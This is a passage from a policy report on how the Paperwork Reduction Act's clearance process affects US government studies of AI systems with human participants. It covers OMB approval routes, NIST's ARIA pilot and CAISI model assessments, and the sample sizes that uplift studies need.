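The estimate of six to nine months dates from 2009 or earlier, and some of the sources that give it rely on earlier ones. A Department of Health and Human Services page archived in 2009, *Guidance for Completing an Information Collection Request (ICR)*, gave that range for the whole process. Shapiro gave it in a 2012 report for ACUS and repeated it in 2018, citing the earlier report. The PDF of Mechanick's study, published by the Niskanen Center (2025), quotes the 2012 report in a footnote, but its main text gives an average of nine months, the top of Shapiro's range. OIRA also uses the range, but describes it as what most agencies estimate.

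These are estimates, and no published average based on measured clearance times appears to exist. Part of the process should be measurable, because OIRA's public database, reginfo.gov, records when OMB received each request and when it finished its review. But the site has no API and shows at most 1,000 results per search, according to *reginfo-tools* (Marcum, 2026), a former OIRA official's account of software for searching it. Marcum's software gets around the limit by splitting large searches by month. Researchers can also download the data in bulk.

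Even a full analysis of OMB's review times would not settle the main dispute. Each package gives the date of the first notice, so a researcher could measure the time from that notice to approval. But this would exclude the drafting and internal review before the notice, where some of the longest avoidable delays may occur.

An average for all requests could also mislead anyone planning an AI study. About 30% of OIRA's reviews from 2021 to 2024 were of requests to extend existing collections without changes, according to the Niskanen Center. Those requests are probably easier to review than a new experiment with a control group. None of the published estimates is specific to AI evaluations.

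### Changes to the questionnaire or the AI system

Evaluators often discover problems only after a study has begun, and AI systems can change during the study. The steps an agency must take depend on how much a change affects the collection. The AI examples here are inferred from OIRA's general rules.

| Type of change | What the agency must do | Example from the chatbot study |
|---|---|---|
| De minimis | Make the change without OMB's approval | Enlarge the box in which people type their questions |
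| Non-substantive | Get OMB's approval, without public comment | Reword a question that early participants misunderstood |
| Substantive | Publish both notices and get OMB's approval | Add questions about whether people would let an AI system file their application |

A de minimis change affects the look and feel of a collection without altering what the agency collects or adding to the burden. Minor wording changes can qualify. *Guidance on Implementing Section 3(e) of Executive Order 14168* (Mancini, 2025), a memorandum from OIRA, let agencies replace "gender" with "sex" in a question without approval if the possible answers stayed the same. Adding or removing an answer was more than de minimis.

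By that reasoning, an agency following the president's order of September 2026 might also change "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" in a questionnaire without asking OMB. But someone asked whether they trust "super intelligence" to explain food assistance may imagine something very different from a chatbot. If the new wording is likely to change people's answers, the agency would be wise to consult its desk officer.

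Non-substantive changes go further but generally introduce no new concepts or uses for the data. OMB can often approve them within days, according to Revesz. The boundary with substantive changes is uncertain because OIRA may treat a similar change differently in two collections, as Mancini acknowledges. An agency can hedge by publishing the first notice for a full revision straight away, then abandoning that slower process if OIRA accepts the change as non-substantive.

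Replacing the model behind the chatbot does not necessarily change the collection. The Act covers the questions that the agency puts to people, so if the questions, tasks, participants and purpose stay the same, the original approval should still hold. If the agency names one version of a model in its request, testing another might go beyond what OMB approved, so a request to test "the agency's chatbot" would be safer.

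Clearance is harder when the new system does something the old one could not. Suppose the developer adds a feature that reads photographs of payslips, and the agency wants to ask people whether they would upload theirs. That question introduces a new concept, so the agency would probably need to go through both comment periods again. It could keep using the approved questionnaire in the meantime, but it would learn nothing about the feature most likely to worry people.

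In *The Paperwork Reduction Act Doesn’t Reduce Paperwork*, Meyers (2026) criticises the process for making agencies submit detailed paperwork well before they have settled how a programme will work, and argues that it obstructs repeated improvement. Meyers is writing about government programmes in general, but the criticism applies at least as strongly to AI, because a developer may change the system after the agency has designed its study.

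Agencies can avoid some of this trouble by planning for changes in the original request. Shelanski allows OMB to treat larger changes as non-substantive if the public has had a chance to comment on the options and on the circumstances that would trigger them. The chatbot request could, for example, list additional tasks that the agency will use if the system becomes able to read documents.

Revesz sets out a similar method for forms. In both notices and in the supporting statement, the agency describes its planned user tests and the kinds of changes that might follow, but it need not list the exact test questions. In his example, an agency watches up to fifty people fill in a form over three years, finds that some questions confuse them and gets OMB's approval to revise or remove those questions without further public comment. OMB can still refuse a change or require more comment. An agency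 also cannot describe in advance a capability that nobody has foreseen.

### The pace of new models

Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which others can download and run. NIST's CAISI (2026) finished assessing it 22 days later, on 8 July, using tests that needed no clearance. Z.ai released the next version, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, according to NIST.

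GLM-5.3 came out 59 days after GLM-5.2. If an agency had published its first notice for a public study of GLM-5.2 on the day that model came out, the first 60-day comment period would have ended on 15 August, a day after GLM-5.3's release. The agency could have received approval in mid-September 2026 at the earliest, or in mid-March 2027 if clearance had taken nine months from GLM-5.2's release.

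*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights, the numbers that make up the model, for two weeks of safety evaluation. For anyone who needed to download the model, this lengthened the gap to about 73 days, still less than the two comment periods combined. This is one interval from one developer, so it is weak evidence of the average.

More capable systems also become widely available while an agency waits. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. An agency that began a nine-month clearance when GPT-5.2 was released would have been ready to test it with the public in September 2026. By then, GLM-5.2 had been available to download for about three months.

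An evaluation can remain useful after a newer model is released. An agency may keep an older model in its chatbot for months after the developer has replaced it, and an evaluation of that model is still relevant to the people using the chatbot. Some findings may also apply to later models. For example, applicants who misunderstand the term "gross income" may do so whichever system uses it. Results about how often a system gives wrong advice are likely to become outdated sooner.

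The agency can also reuse its questionnaire on later models while the approval lasts, which can be up to three years, if its request allowed for this. Testing a new version every two months with 1,200 new people each time would involve 7,200 people a year and a burden of 7,200 × 1 × ⅓ = 2,400 hours. An agency that had requested only 400 hours would have to return to OMB, whereas requesting 2,400 at the start would let it begin testing each new version as soon as it had recruited participants.

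Asking the same questions in each study makes it easier to compare the models. It also means that clearance would delay the first study much more than the later ones, provided the questions remained suitable. But the agency may learn little about a system that completes someone's whole application by asking questions written for a chatbot that explains the rules.

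## Faster routes and exemptions

An agency that expects to run many similar studies can ask OMB to approve a plan for all of them in advance, which OMB calls a generic clearance. Each study then gets only a short review instead of going through both comment periods. Several of the other faster routes work only if the agency or its department already has a generic clearance of the right kind, so how soon an agency can start an AI study depends partly on which clearances are already in place.

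### Generic clearance

Sunstein set out the terms in a May 2010 memorandum, *Paperwork Reduction Act – Generic Clearances*. An agency can use a generic clearance when it plans several collections with very similar methods, when OMB can judge in advance whether they are necessary and useful, and when the agency cannot yet settle the details of each one. A series of chatbot tests fits this description well. The agency knows it will want people to try each new version and answer questions about it, but it cannot predict which of the chatbot's answers will confuse them.

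The plan itself goes through the full process, and approval lasts for up to the usual three years. Because nobody outside government comments on the individual studies, the agency has to describe them as completely as it can. It must explain its methods, the kinds of people it will question, how it will use the answers and how it will keep each study within the approved terms. A plan to "survey" the public is too vague. The agency must also estimate a burden cap, the most hours of respondents' time that the studies can take each year. With a cap of 2,400 hours, it could run the half-hour trial with 1,200 people four times a year.

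For each study, the agency then sends OMB the script or questionnaire. This review takes ten business days, according to Mechanick. If the study goes beyond the approved plan, OMB sends the submission back or makes the agency follow the full process.

One agency can take the lead on a generic clearance that covers several agencies. Revesz also reminded offices without a generic clearance of their own that they can use those OMB has approved for their whole department. An office building its first chatbot may therefore already have a ten-day route available.

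The National Park Service has used generic clearance particularly well. It built a catalogue of tested questions and approved sampling methods that park managers could use to quickly put together a survey about a current problem. An agency could build a similar catalogue for evaluating AI, with standard questions about whether people understood, believed and acted on an answer.

Some kinds of generic clearance restrict who can take part. The one OMB designed for customer satisfaction surveys covers only people with experience of the programme, so an agency could use it to survey food assistance recipients about the chatbot, but not to survey a random sample of adults. It is also unsuitable when companies may fear that their regulator will penalise them for their answers, so a regulator could hardly use it to ask AI developers how often their systems fail.

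### The fast track

In 2011 OMB created a quicker version for feedback on public services. In *New Fast-Track Process for Collecting Service Delivery Feedback*, Sunstein and Zients (2011) told agencies they could consider a qualifying study approved unless OMB notified them otherwise within five days. OMB's *FAQs for New Fast-Track Process for Collecting Service Delivery Feedback* specifies that these are business days. The agency completes a short form and attaches the questions as participants will see them, with screenshots if the questionnaire is online.

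An agency needs a generic clearance for qualitative feedback before it can use the fast track. All fifteen cabinet departments and more than thirty smaller agencies joined the original government-wide request. In 2016 the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, had nearly 100 collections cleared this way, according to Shelanski. Agencies still maintain these clearances. For example, Federal Student Aid's *Comment Request* (2026) sought comments on one in May.

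To qualify, a study must be voluntary, uncontroversial and low in burden, and its purpose must be to improve a service, a product or communication materials. It must be useful without statistical rigour, and the agency must not intend to publish the results.

The chatbot trial would probably not be too large for the fast track. OMB gives three examples of low burden: a 15-minute survey of 2,000 people (500 hours), two-hour focus groups with 100 people (200 hours), and a five-minute comment card from 10,000 people (about 833 hours). At 600 hours, the trial falls within that range. The agency could also ask people to rate the chatbot from 1 to 5. It could recruit people who had never applied for food assistance, because the fast track covers potential customers.

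The trial's purpose is a bigger obstacle. OMB excludes surveys whose results must be statistically rigorous because they will support significant policy or resource decisions. It also excludes programme evaluation, performance measurement, and basic research that does not directly improve the agency's service. Topics that are potentially controversial or raise significant concerns for other agencies are also ineligible.

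### Improving a chatbot or publishing a finding

The fast track, like the 2024 memorandum on user tests, is better suited to finding problems to fix than to measuring how common they are. If 300 of the 1,200 participants misread the chatbot's explanation of the income limit, designers can rewrite the explanation whether the share of all applicants who would misread it is 25% or 15%.

If an agency has to release fast-track results, OMB requires it to say that they are qualitative and cannot be generalised to the population. Readers would therefore have little reason to trust the 25% if the agency published it as an estimate for all applicants.

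Safety questions are often even harder to fit into the fast track. An agency might want to know whether the chatbot gives worse advice to people with poor English and, if so, whether to withdraw it. The agency would need enough people in each group to distinguish a real difference from chance. The result would guide a significant decision, and the topic might well be controversial. An uplift study on biological weapons would fit even less well, since it would not improve any public service.

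These limits come from the fast track's terms, and other generic clearances can be less strict. Sunstein's 2010 memorandum allows statistical methods if the agency describes them in its plan, and it cites an Internal Revenue Service clearance that covers qualitative and quantitative surveys. The Food and Drug Administration has a generic clearance until June 2028 for quantitative testing of its communications, according to PRIA's *FDA Paperwork Approvals Keep Bottled Water and Animal Feed Rolling*, a summary on a website that tracks federal notices.

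An agency could therefore ask OMB for a generic clearance for rigorous chatbot trials, describing the sampling method and comparison groups in advance. If OMB agreed, each trial would need only about ten business days of review, and the law would not have to change. OMB might be reluctant to approve trials whose results could embarrass an agency or a vendor, since most generic clearances cover uncontroversial work, though Sunstein does not present this as an absolute condition.

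### Customer-feedback clearances

Another kind of generic clearance comes from section 280 of OMB's Circular A-11, which gives agencies instructions mainly on the federal budget. The section's current edition, *Managing Customer Experience and Improving Service Delivery* (2025), applies most heavily to "High Impact Service Providers", which OMB selects because they serve very many people or greatly affect the people they serve. Each provider chooses at least one service to improve, asks people OMB's standard survey questions after they use it, and reports the results to OMB every quarter.

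These surveys need approval under an OMB "umbrella clearance." A department can set one up from OMB's templates and must renew it every three years. OMB's performance office and an OIRA analyst then review each survey. The agency publishes no further notices, but section 280 sets no deadline for this review.

The clearances can cover more than short satisfaction surveys. The Veterans Experience Office's *Clearance for A-11 Section 280 Improving Customer Experience Information Collection* covers observation, interviews, questionnaires and focus groups, and allows qualitative and quantitative work. Participation must be voluntary. The office takes steps to keep people anonymous, and it must use the results to improve federal services.

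Section 280 also leaves more room for publication than the fast track. According to PRIA's *GSA Wants Agencies to Ask Customers How They Feel*, which summarises a General Services Administration notice, an agency that wants to share results externally must add caveats about how far they generalise, and must send OMB the summary and caveats before release. The agency running the chatbot trial could thus publish a summary of its results on these terms.

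For AI, the greater weakness is that the standard surveys do not measure whether answers are correct. If the chatbot wrongly tells someone that they do not qualify for food assistance, they may still give it five stars for a quick and polite answer. To find out whether people left with correct information, the agency would need to give them test cases with known answers. OMB advises providers that run only one survey to place it at or near the end of the process, where it will also miss people who gave up earlier.

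The Department of Agriculture (USDA), which runs the federal food assistance programme, renewed its own section 280 clearance this year. USDA published its request for public comments on 27 January (*Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, 2026). The renewal request reached OIRA 71 days later, on 8 April (*Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposals, Submissions, and Approvals*, 2026). USDA asked for 36 months from the date of approval, and the clearance now runs until 31 May 2029, so OMB probably approved it in May.

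USDA's renewal took between 94 and 124 days from the notice, even though USDA asked for no changes. This is only one case, but it suggests that an agency without the right clearance should expect to spend several months getting one. Agencies make the effort because a single clearance can cover many responses, and USDA's covers 2,040,000.

Recent guidance does not appear to have made any of these routes faster. OMB's 2025 edition of section 280 mainly updates the list of responsible officials and the timetable for service providers. Mancini's February 2025 memorandum dealt with how forms ask about sex, and no 2026 OIRA memorandum appears to change how these routes work.

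### Emergency clearance

An agency without a suitable generic clearance can ask for emergency processing. Under eCFR's *Emergency processing*, the request must include a written determination that the agency needs the information before the normal periods end and that the collection is essential to its mission. The agency must also show that it cannot reasonably follow the normal procedure, for one of these reasons, as Shelanski sets them out:

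- the normal procedure is reasonably likely to cause public harm;
- an unanticipated event has occurred;
- the normal procedure is reasonably likely to prevent or disrupt the collection, or to make the agency miss a deadline set by statute or a court.

OIRA can then shorten or waive the comment periods. Shelanski promises prompt action but gives no number of days.

The release of a new model would seldom count as an unanticipated event, because developers release them so often. An agency would have a better case if it learned that its chatbot was telling eligible families that they did not qualify. It might then want to ask recent users what they had been told and whether they had given up their claims. OMB might reply that the agency should switch the chatbot off first, but the agency would still need to find the families it had misled, and it could argue that waiting months to ask them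 would cause further harm.

The third reason could also apply to AI. If a developer offered an agency only six weeks of access to an unreleased system, two comment periods would prevent any public test of it. The agency would still have to show that the test was essential to its mission, which might be hard if it had no plans to use the system. No published decision appears to settle whether OMB would accept this argument.

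Emergency approval lasts at most 180 days. That is plenty of time for a single trial with 1,200 people, but an agency that wants to continue for longer also needs ordinary clearance. If it started both on the same day and ordinary clearance took nine months, it would have to stop collecting answers for about three months, whereas there would be no gap if clearance took five months.

### Common forms

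OIRA introduced common forms in 2012 so that agencies could reuse one another's approved collections. A host agency first gets a form approved through the ordinary process. Any other agency that wants identical information for the same purpose can then adopt the form by giving OIRA its own respondent count and burden estimate, without issuing a new public notice.

OIRA has not published an example for AI, but the method would suit a standard questionnaire about government chatbots. If the General Services Administration acted as host, the agencies that handle food assistance, pensions and visas could ask their users the same questions and compare the results. But no agency could add its own questions under the common form. A visa office worried about translation errors would need separate approval to ask about them, or would have to persuade the host to include the question from the start.

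### Exemptions in existing law

Congress has exempted some research from the Act entirely. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency, needs no clearance for "the voluntary collection of information during the conduct of research". If NIH researchers asked 1,200 volunteers to try a medical chatbot and complete a questionnaire, they could probably start without OMB's approval.

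The Good Science Project, a science policy group, points out that the Act also contains important provisions on privacy, statistics and open data, and questions what it means to exempt NIH from all of them. This is a drawback of exempting a body from the whole Act when the complaint is about delay. NIH also does not seem to treat the exemption as covering everything it does, since its *Submission for OMB Review; 30-Day Comment Request* (2026) concerns a generic clearance for pilot testing and customer satisfaction work on its communication and education materials.

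Congress gave a similar exemption to the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for veterans. U.S. Code's *Inapplicability of Paperwork Reduction Act to research activities* (2022) uses the same phrase about voluntary collection during research. It also covers "individuals or entities affiliated with" the administration, so a university affiliated with a veterans' hospital could run a trial of an AI diagnostic tool without clearance. The exemption does not mention the rest of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which would have to use one of the other routes to test, for example, a chatbot that explains disability payments.

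Other exemptions are narrower. A 2022 provision in the U.S. Code exempts voluntary questions that the Secretary of Health and Human Services asks blood donors or potential donors. The Congressional Research Service cites another exemption for voluntary collections of information in public health emergencies, and notes that Congress has also considered exempting customer research.

NIST's AI centre cannot use the NIH or veterans' exemption for its own research, although NIST does have generic clearances. It is less clear whether an exemption would cover a joint project. If NIH scientists ran an experiment on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, and NIST had suggested the topic, the wording of the NIH exemption would seem to cover it because NIH was conducting the research. But if NIST paid for the experiment and controlled its design, OMB might regard it as NIST's collection.

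### The chatbot trial on each route

The waiting times below don't include time for drafting and internal review. The agency wants to test 1,200 people, compare those who use the chatbot with those who don't, and publish what share of each group understands the rules.

| Route | Wait | What the agency gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clearance | At least 90 days | Nothing, if the method is sound |
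| New generic clearance | At least 90 days, then about 14 for each trial | Methods and topics outside the approved plan |
| Existing generic clearance | About 14 days | The comparison and the published estimate, unless the plan allows them |
| Fast track | About 7 days | The comparison, planned publication and any use in major decisions |
| Section 280, with an existing clearance | No fixed limit | Publication without caveats; usually the comparison group, since the purpose is service feedback |
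| Emergency clearance | No fixed limit | Nothing in the design, but the agency must meet the criteria and finish within 180 days |
| Existing common form | No new comment period, but OIRA must approve its use | Its own choice of questions |
| NIH or veterans' health exemption | None under the Act | Not available to an agency that runs food assistance |

An agency can also combine the fast track with the standard process. Sunstein and Zients list testing draft questions for a later, statistically rigorous survey as a suitable use of the fast track. The agency could publish its first notice for the full trial and, a week or so later, begin testing the questionnaire on sixty people. OMB notes that some agencies already use the 60-day comment period to refine a draft questionnaire, so the pilot need not add any time. The pilot might also reveal a bad answer from the chatbot, which the agency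 could correct months before the full trial began.

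## Government tests of AI models with human participants

Most of the AI model tests that NIST has published involve only software, so the Paperwork Reduction Act doesn't apply to them. The main exception is a 2024 pilot called ARIA, in which people tried out seven AI applications.

### Tests without participants

In April 2026 NIST's AI centre, then called CAISI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in areas such as cybersecurity, software engineering and mathematics. To combine the results, CAISI adapted a statistical method from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the gap between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

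chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI reported ability on a scale where every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the leading US models, although by DeepSeek's own figures it matched models that were two months old. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks used tasks that were not public, so developers were unlikely to have trained on them. On one of these, a software engineering test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

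CAISI published these results on 1 May, within about a month of running the tests. Its summer assessment of GLM-5.2 was similarly quick.

On 27 July 2026, NIST announced a larger programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which developers can volunteer models for testing on hidden data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety video. Outside researchers can also contribute datasets, and NIST will test leading models on them.

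The Act could still affect how NIST recruits developers for such a programme, because a standard application form open to ten or more developers may itself be a collection of information, though NIST may already have clearance for its forms.

### The ARIA pilot

ARIA stands for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that human testers can reveal effects "that are not known ahead of time". NIST therefore wanted to combine automated tests with red-teaming and field tests of the same applications.

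Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, NIST's report on the pilot. All were chatbots built on language models, and NIST tested them in three scenarios, each a harmless substitute for a more serious risk:

- In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. Spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information.
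- In Meal Planner, it had to respect the user's diet, allergies and preferences. This stood in for systems that serve some groups of people worse than others.
- In Pathfinder, it had to give accurate travel advice. This tested whether it would confidently state falsehoods.

The pilot had 51 red-teamers, who tried to make the chatbots break these rules, and 19 field testers, who used the chatbots as they normally would. Both groups then filled in a standard questionnaire. Field testers rated, for example, how accurate and complete the information was, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip.

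Seven trained annotators judged the conversations separately. According to NIST (2025), they made 1,582 annotations of 508 conversations. NIST then combined their judgements with the questionnaires into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published these examples:

| Source of the score | Application A (travel) | Application B (TV) | Application C (meals) |
|---|---|---|---|
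| Automated prompts, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red-teaming, red-teamers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field test, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field test, field testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Field testers rated the travel and meal chatbots as less risky than the annotators did, but rated the TV chatbot as more risky. Their score of 5.00 for the TV chatbot came from middling marks for how helpful, complete and satisfying it was, though their typical answer on whether it had revealed spoilers was 0, the lowest possible. The annotators scored the same conversations at 3.26 for broken rules.

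One possible explanation is that a chatbot also broke the rules if it withheld information it was allowed to give, which would annoy users without spoiling anything. Another is that people who have not seen a series may not recognise a spoiler. As with wrong advice from the benefits chatbot, an evaluator needs an expert's judgement as well as the user's opinion.

Including human testers also changed the overall scores. NIST calculated each chatbot's score by averaging the annotators' and testers' scores within each of the three kinds of test, then taking the highest average. The travel chatbot's score came from red-teaming, the TV chatbot's from the field test and the meal chatbot's from the automated prompts. Without human testers, the travel chatbot would have scored 0.72 instead of 2.88, and the TV chatbot 2.29 instead of 4.29.

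These are weak grounds for general conclusions. The automated part used only three to eight prompts per scenario, so a fuller benchmark might have caught the same problems. NIST also warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application and task. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which describes the scoring method, says that until the method has better ways to measure uncertainty, it is better suited to describing models than to comparing them directly.

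### Where ARIA found its testers

*The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) states in a footnote that the pilot's field testers "will be federal government volunteers". If they participated as part of their jobs, NIST probably needed no clearance to give them questionnaires.

*Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), dated 5 June 2024, already required approval from NIST's Research Protections Office, which reviews the ethics of studies on people, but its footnote did not specify who the field testers would be. NIST added the sentence about federal volunteers in the version of 16 August, about two weeks before testing began.

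NIST may have chosen federal volunteers to save time, though the footnote gives no reason for the choice. NIST published the first version of the plan on 21 May and opened testing on 2 September, 104 days later. Ordinary clearance usually takes much longer, so a public field test on that timetable would have needed a faster route. Federal volunteers also appear to have been cheaper. According to the same footnote, people who take part in later evaluations will be paid, which implies that the pilot's volunteers were not.

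Using federal staff limited what NIST could learn. One question in the June draft was whether people from different demographic groups had different experiences with the chatbots. NIST could not answer that by testing nineteen government employees, who are also probably more used to official language and office software than the average member of the public.

The red-teamers, by contrast, came at least partly from the public. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran an online red-teaming contest as part of the pilot, open to any US resident aged 18 or over. They report that 457 people enrolled, far more than the pilot's 51 red-teamers. The difference may be because some of those who enrolled never tested anything, or because NIST used only some of their sessions.

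ARIA's red-teaming is an example of a contest that might fall outside the Act until the organiser adds a standard questionnaire. Its 51 red-teamers were asked how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and whether they would use the chatbot again. These questions look like a collection of information unless nearly all the red-teamers were federal employees or an exclusion applied.

It also looks like NIST's own collection. In *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) list recruiting and managing both groups of testers among NIST's tasks, along with providing the scenarios and testing protocols. The nonprofit and NIST were also closely connected. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence is an author of the pilot's evaluation plan, which lists her as a NIST associate.

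It is not publicly clear which clearance, if any, covered the questionnaire. NIST's report reprints it without an OMB control number, but the version that testers saw may have had one. NIST could have used one of its generic clearances, or it might have concluded that an exclusion applied or that Humane Intelligence was running the contest on its own behalf.

### How many people an uplift study needs

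NIST's next work with human participants may be on uplift. NIST is now taking comments on a draft on that subject, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. The topic covers more than dangerous uses of AI. In a March announcement about privacy in AI testing, CAISI (2026) also mentioned measuring "workforce or productivity uplift".

In the simplest design, researchers give a randomly chosen half of the participants access to an AI model and compare the two groups' average scores. They need enough participants to tell a real difference from chance. By convention, researchers call a difference of half a standard deviation moderate. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores vary. If it is 20 marks on a test, a moderate difference is 10 marks.

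To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people, where d is the effect in standard deviations:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

For a moderate effect, this is 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.25, or about 63 people in each group and 126 in all. A study with ten people, five in each group, would have about a 12% chance of detecting the effect. Ten people would give an 80% chance only if AI raised scores by about 35 marks instead of 10. Without clearance, the Act normally allows at most nine people.

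| Design | True effect of AI | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | Large (0.8 standard deviations) | 50 |
| Two groups | Moderate (0.5) | 126 |
| Two groups | Small (0.2) | 784 |
| Same people with and without AI, scores moderately correlated (0.5) | Moderate (0.5) | 32 |
| Same people with and without AI, scores strongly correlated (0.8) | Moderate (0.5) | 13 |

Testing each person both with and without the AI requires far fewer participants, because each person serves as their own comparison. But people who use the AI first may learn something that helps them later without it, which would make the AI look less useful than it is. Even the most favourable design in the table needs more than nine people.

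A study of nine people could detect an overwhelming effect. Suppose all five people with AI complete a task and all four without it fail. If the AI made no difference, random assignment would produce that split only once in 126 times. An effect that large is possible for a task that novices cannot do at all on their own, but it would be reckless to count on one. A nine-person study that found no significant uplift in planning a cyberattack, for example, would be very little evidence that the model was safe.

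Studies of public services can need even more people. The agency with the benefits chatbot would need about 196 people in each group to detect a fall from 20% to 10% in the share of applicants who make mistakes. With the 600 people per group in its planned trial, it could detect a difference as small as about 6.5 percentage points.

An evaluator can often recruit a sample of this size without clearance by using federal employees. A sample of 126 civil servants might be good for an uplift study of routine office work, but it would be poor for a study of whether AI helps untrained people with laboratory work if many of them were NIST scientists.

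### NIST's generic clearances

NIST's existing generic clearance for decision science, the study of how people and organisations make choices, might cover some of this research. *Generic Clearance for Decision Science Data Collections*, the supporting statement for the original request, records that NIST published its two notices in March and June 2021, 101 days apart, and received no comments on either.

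The clearance is large. NIST's renewal notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (Federal Register, 2024), estimates 30,000 respondents and 15,000 hours a year. An uplift study with 126 people for three hours each would use 378 hours, or 2.5% of the total. Even a field test with 3,000 people for an hour each would use only 20%, though NIST's other researchers also need some of the hours.

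The terms also suit research better than those of OMB's fast track for customer feedback. NIST may pay participants if it justifies the payment, and it may use the results in journal articles and reports. For each study, it must send OMB the questionnaire and proposed statistical methods, and explain the strengths and weaknesses of the design.

Whether the clearance covers AI is a harder question. The supporting statement lists infrastructure resilience, community planning, sustainability, cybersecurity and manufacturing, but not AI. It describes the purpose as understanding decisions by current and potential users of NIST's methods, data and products. A study of how security staff use NIST guidance with an AI assistant would fit well. An experiment on whether a commercial model helps novices find software flaws would at least concern cybersecurity, but the novices would not be using anything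 from NIST. A biology experiment would be even harder to justify.

A field test like ARIA's falls somewhere in between. Whether people act on a chatbot's travel advice is a question about decisions, and NIST could argue that the study would improve its own measurement methods. ARIA's meal-planning scenario might cause a problem, though, because NIST promises in the supporting statement to collect no sensitive data and answers "Not applicable" to a question about such matters as religious beliefs. People planning a meal may well tell the chatbot that they keep kosher or have a medical condition.

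OMB might accept a broad reading, since NIST describes its list of topics as open-ended. If it did, NIST could expect an answer in about ten business days instead of several months. Otherwise, NIST could propose adding AI when it next renews the clearance. If OMB granted the 2024 request for the usual three years, that will be in 2027, the same year comments on the uplift draft close.

NIST has also held a generic clearance for usability studies. That clearance would suit a study of whether people can operate a test chatbot and where they get stuck, but an uplift study goes well beyond usability because it measures what people can achieve with the AI.

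### Partners that can recruit participants

NIST can also work with organisations that already have access to participants. Humane Intelligence enrolled hundreds of people for the ARIA contest within weeks. A university could enrol its students, and an AI company could enrol its customers. NIST would still need clearance if it commissioned the questions, because it would then be the sponsor.

In October 2024, Humane Intelligence and a US government partner ran a second red-teaming event at a cybersecurity conference, with participants chosen from the 30 top scorers in the first. They tested products from four companies and judged how useful a NIST list of AI risks was as a guide. Kennedy and colleagues do not name the government partner, so the public cannot easily tell who sponsored the event or check whether it needed clearance or had it.

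NIST's AI consortium might provide a looser arrangement. NIST says the consortium has six task groups working on AI measurement and evaluation. A member could design an uplift study for its own purposes and share the results with the group, probably without making NIST the sponsor.

NIST could also use answers that someone else has already collected. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit whose software lets researchers analyse data without the owner handing it over. If a large employer had already run a trial of an AI assistant among its staff, NIST might be able to use this kind of software to analyse the results without asking the staff anything. AITE could work similarly if a researcher contributed a dataset that included human scores on the same tasks. Either approach would save NIST months, but NIST would have to accept the questions the original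 researchers had chosen.

The UK's AI Security Institute runs human studies of its own, and NIST could learn from those without sponsoring them.

### Whether the Act has held up a test

No public record appears to show the Act delaying, shrinking or redirecting a US government test of an AI model. The closest case is ARIA's use of federal volunteers. NIST may have avoided public field testers because of the Act's clearance process, but the choice is equally consistent with a small pilot that had little money and time.

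It is similarly unclear what happened to the full ARIA evaluation. NIST had planned it for spring 2025 and expected it to eventually involve hundreds of red-teamers and thousands of field testers. No results appear to have been published by December 2026. Clearance alone does not explain this well. If NIST had requested clearance when it published the August 2024 plan, even a nine-month process would have ended in May 2025, and an evaluation on that scale would have justified the effort.

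The project also fell behind after the testers' answers were in, when it needed no further clearance under the Act. Testing for the pilot was due to end in October 2024 and the analysis in January 2025, but NIST did not publish its report until November 2025. The project had also lost at least one senior researcher, Reva Schwartz, the lead author of the evaluation plan, who was working for a private company by October 2025, according to the affiliations that Kennedy and colleagues list.

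Clearance records would provide direct evidence that the Act had affected ARIA if they showed a request to OMB for a public field test, followed by a long wait or a cut in the number of participants. If NIST never made a request, it would be harder to tell whether fear of the process had deterred NIST or whether it had dropped the larger evaluation for other reasons. Answering that would require internal emails or accounts from the people involved.

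## Testing AI in public services, and what else delays it

There is little sign that agencies test the AI tools they give their own staff much more thoroughly than the ones they offer the public, even though testing staff tools usually requires no clearance. This suggests that clearance is not the main obstacle to testing AI in public services.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

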